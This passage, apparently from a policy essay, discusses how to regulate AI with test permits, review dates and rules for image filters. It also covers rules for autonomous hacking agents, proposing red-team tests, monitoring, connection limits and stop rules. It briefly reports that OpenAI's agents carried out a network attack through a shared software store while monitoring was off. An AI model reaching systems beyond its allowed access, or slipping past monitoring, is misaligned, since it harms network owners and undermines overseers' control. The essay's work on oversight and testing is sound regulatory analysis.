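The economic theory for test permits comes from Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer has a new AI system that might harm people who don't use it, and the developer is more optimistic about this than the regulator. The regulator decides in two stages:

1. If the expected benefit to one more user is greater than the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test with a fixed maximum number of users.
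2. After the test, the regulator uses what it has learned to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it.

More testers make it likelier that the test will reveal the danger, but they also do more harm in the meantime. The best number of testers is

κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the number of potential users, and κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of revealing the danger. With fewer testers, the chance of revealing it is (testers ÷ κ)^α. Λ is the expected gain per user from being able to make an informed decision later, divided by the expected net harm of adding one tester now.

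For illustration, suppose there are a million potential users, 10,000 testers would settle the question, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The regulator should then allow 2,500 testers, which gives an even chance of learning the answer. If each tester does twice as much net harm, Λ halves and the regulator should allow only 625.

A tax or a damages claim would work less well in this model than a cap on testers. An optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases too early. A higher tax could correct for that, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and the developer would gain by pretending to be worried. Damages also cannot exceed what the company can pay. A cap avoids these problems because an optimistic developer will test up to the cap.

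The Oklahoma City flights were a test of this kind, whereas the 1973 permits in effect allowed almost no one to test. Financial regulators have more experience with such tests. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "sandbox", in which firms try new products on a limited group of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes and supervised tests in real-world conditions. EDRi says the 2026 amendments weakened or complicated the safeguards for both. It is too early to tell whether the AI sandboxes will produce evidence that changes a rule.

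Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse a limited release. This is reasonable for a service that runs on the company's own computers, but not for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

### Review dates

The AI Act tells the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The nudification ban came from the governments of the member states, not from that review. They added it in March 2026 to the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

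Lawmakers acted on a scandal without a scheduled review. A review date is more useful when a rule forbids too much, because nobody is outraged by the absence of a flight or product that never existed. But a date alone is not enough. In 2018 Congress ordered a review every two years, and this did not supply the survey data the FAA lacked. The law should therefore also say who will collect the evidence and how that work will be funded.

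Lawmakers must also choose when a duty begins. The Commission wanted the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to start once technical standards were ready. The final law set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards exist, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Fixed dates may force companies to comply before anyone has agreed on a test. But waiting for a test can take decades, as it did at the FAA, which went fifty years without a noise limit.

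### A rule for an image service

Suppose a government wants to stop a general image service from making sexual images of real people. The harm is easy to describe. The EU ban, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

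An image service can examine the images it makes but can't tell from them whether the people shown consented. The simplest rule would therefore forbid sexual images of any real person. This would be a proxy for a ban on nonconsensual images, and it would block some images that their subjects want. The service also can't reliably tell a real face from an artificial one, so it should treat every uploaded photo of a person as real. These extra restrictions seem a small burden compared with the harm of sexual images made without consent.

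The law could keep a limit of zero for services built to make such images. For a general service, it could let the filter fail on at most 1 in 100,000 requests for a forbidden image. At that rate, 18 of the 1.8 million images in the New York Times's estimate for Grok would have got through.

The company then has to show that its filter is that good. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs to bring this chance down to 5 percent, which takes about 3 ÷ p trials. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total for the same confidence.

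A filter that only just meets the limit would pass the 300,000-trial test about one time in twenty. To pass three times in four, it would have to be about ten times better, failing on one request in a million. If the software that looks for forbidden images catches only 90 percent of them, the tester needs about 333,000 trials instead. A service that makes millions of images could manage tests of this size.

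The trials have to be requests for forbidden images, not a sample of ordinary traffic. If one ordinary request in 1,000 seeks such an image, 300,000 ordinary requests contain only about 300 that test the filter. Even if the filter blocks all 300, the test shows only that it fails less than 1 percent of the time.

Even if the test uses the right kind of request, the calculation has a more serious problem. It assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but people who misuse a service look for wording that defeats the filter, and they share it when they find it. A filter could pass all 300,000 trials and then fail every time on a phrase that nobody had tried. If 1,000 people each made ten images with that phrase before the company blocked it, there would be 10,000 images, as many as the permitted failure rate would allow in a billion requests. Wind and temperature also vary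 from flight to flight and can carry a boom to the ground, but they don't change in response to the rule.

Besides the random trials, the rule therefore needs a second test in which skilled people try to defeat the filter for a set number of hours. The regulator can record how long they take to succeed and make the company repair each weakness before release. The recorded times show how much effort misuse requires, though they don't give a failure rate.

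The rule also has to control what happens after release. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards the EU expects. A company could adopt both and still fail often. A better rule would set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for the company to block a method of evasion after learning of it, and would require the company to report each case. In the example of the shared phrase, the number of victims depends mostly on how long the company takes to block it.

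After investigating nudification sites, Mantzarlis suggested a legal way to test with donated pictures. Test permits could provide this, and testers would have to delete the results. New services could also open to a limited number of users before full release, as in the two-stage model.

To address harm from abroad, the rule could cover any service offered to people in the country, as the EU's already does. It could also let the regulator order app stores, hosting companies and search engines to stop dealing with a service that ignores the rule.

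Finally, the law could require a yearly review based on the companies' reports and the regulator's own tests, which a fee on the companies would fund. The regulator should publish its method before the ban begins. The EU did not manage this with its ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

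### A rule for an agent that can attack networks

An autonomous agent that can break into computer networks is harder to regulate because the same actions are useful when a system's owner has agreed to them. The harm is access without permission, so the rule has to depend on whether the owner gave permission, not on the technique used.

A regulator cannot count break-ins that have not happened yet, so the rule would have to use a proxy. One is tested ability, such as the share of attempts in which the agent takes over a simulated network. Another is whether the agent connects to systems without their owners' agreement, which the rule could forbid even when the agent does no damage. This ban would be closer to the Mach 1 limit, because the operator can check compliance from records. It would also forbid harmless connections, such as reading a public web page, unless the operator had put the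 site on an approved list.

The limit for the contact proxy should be zero. Reaching the level set for the ability proxy should trigger duties such as isolation, continuous monitoring and identity checks on customers rather than a ban, because a ban would also take the tool away from defenders.

Proof is much weaker here than for images. If an agent fails all 12 attempts on a test network, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 22 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's medians of $168 and 15.4 hours per attempt, that would come to about $50,000 and 4,600 hours of running time, though many attempts could run at once. The result would hold only for that network, budget and supporting software, so a low success rate would not prove that an agent is safe.

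A management rule like the one for meat plants would suit daily operation well. The developer would list every route by which the agent could reach the outside world, set a limit for each, monitor it, and stop the agent if it crossed the limit. The list would have to include indirect routes, such as the shared software store that OpenAI's agents used in July. The rule should require the developer both to write this plan and to follow it. It should also apply during testing, since OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the tests that led to July's attack.

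Test permits could work in steps, with the agent starting on a sealed network, moving to the networks of participating companies, and then going on sale to approved customers. The formula for the number of testers is little help, because it assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but one agent can attack thousands of systems. A permit should instead limit the agent's connections, its running time and how many copies run together. The limit on copies matters because many agents carried out July's attack together.

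A country could require foreign developers to meet the same conditions before they sell access to its residents. That would not stop a foreign criminal who runs an open-weight model. The only point of control for such models is the developer's decision to publish, so the developer would have to complete every test before publishing. If the agent could take over well-defended networks, the regulator would have to decide whether to allow publication. A refusal would restrict the model itself, not just its uses.

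The rule would need review much sooner than one for aircraft, because new models soon become too capable for the tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did for the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network. The law could set a review every six months and fund the institute, or a similar body, to keep building harder tests. It could also require companies to report real break-ins, for the regulator to compare with the test scores. If the scores rose and the break-ins did not, the regulator would have reason to relax the duties or choose a better test.
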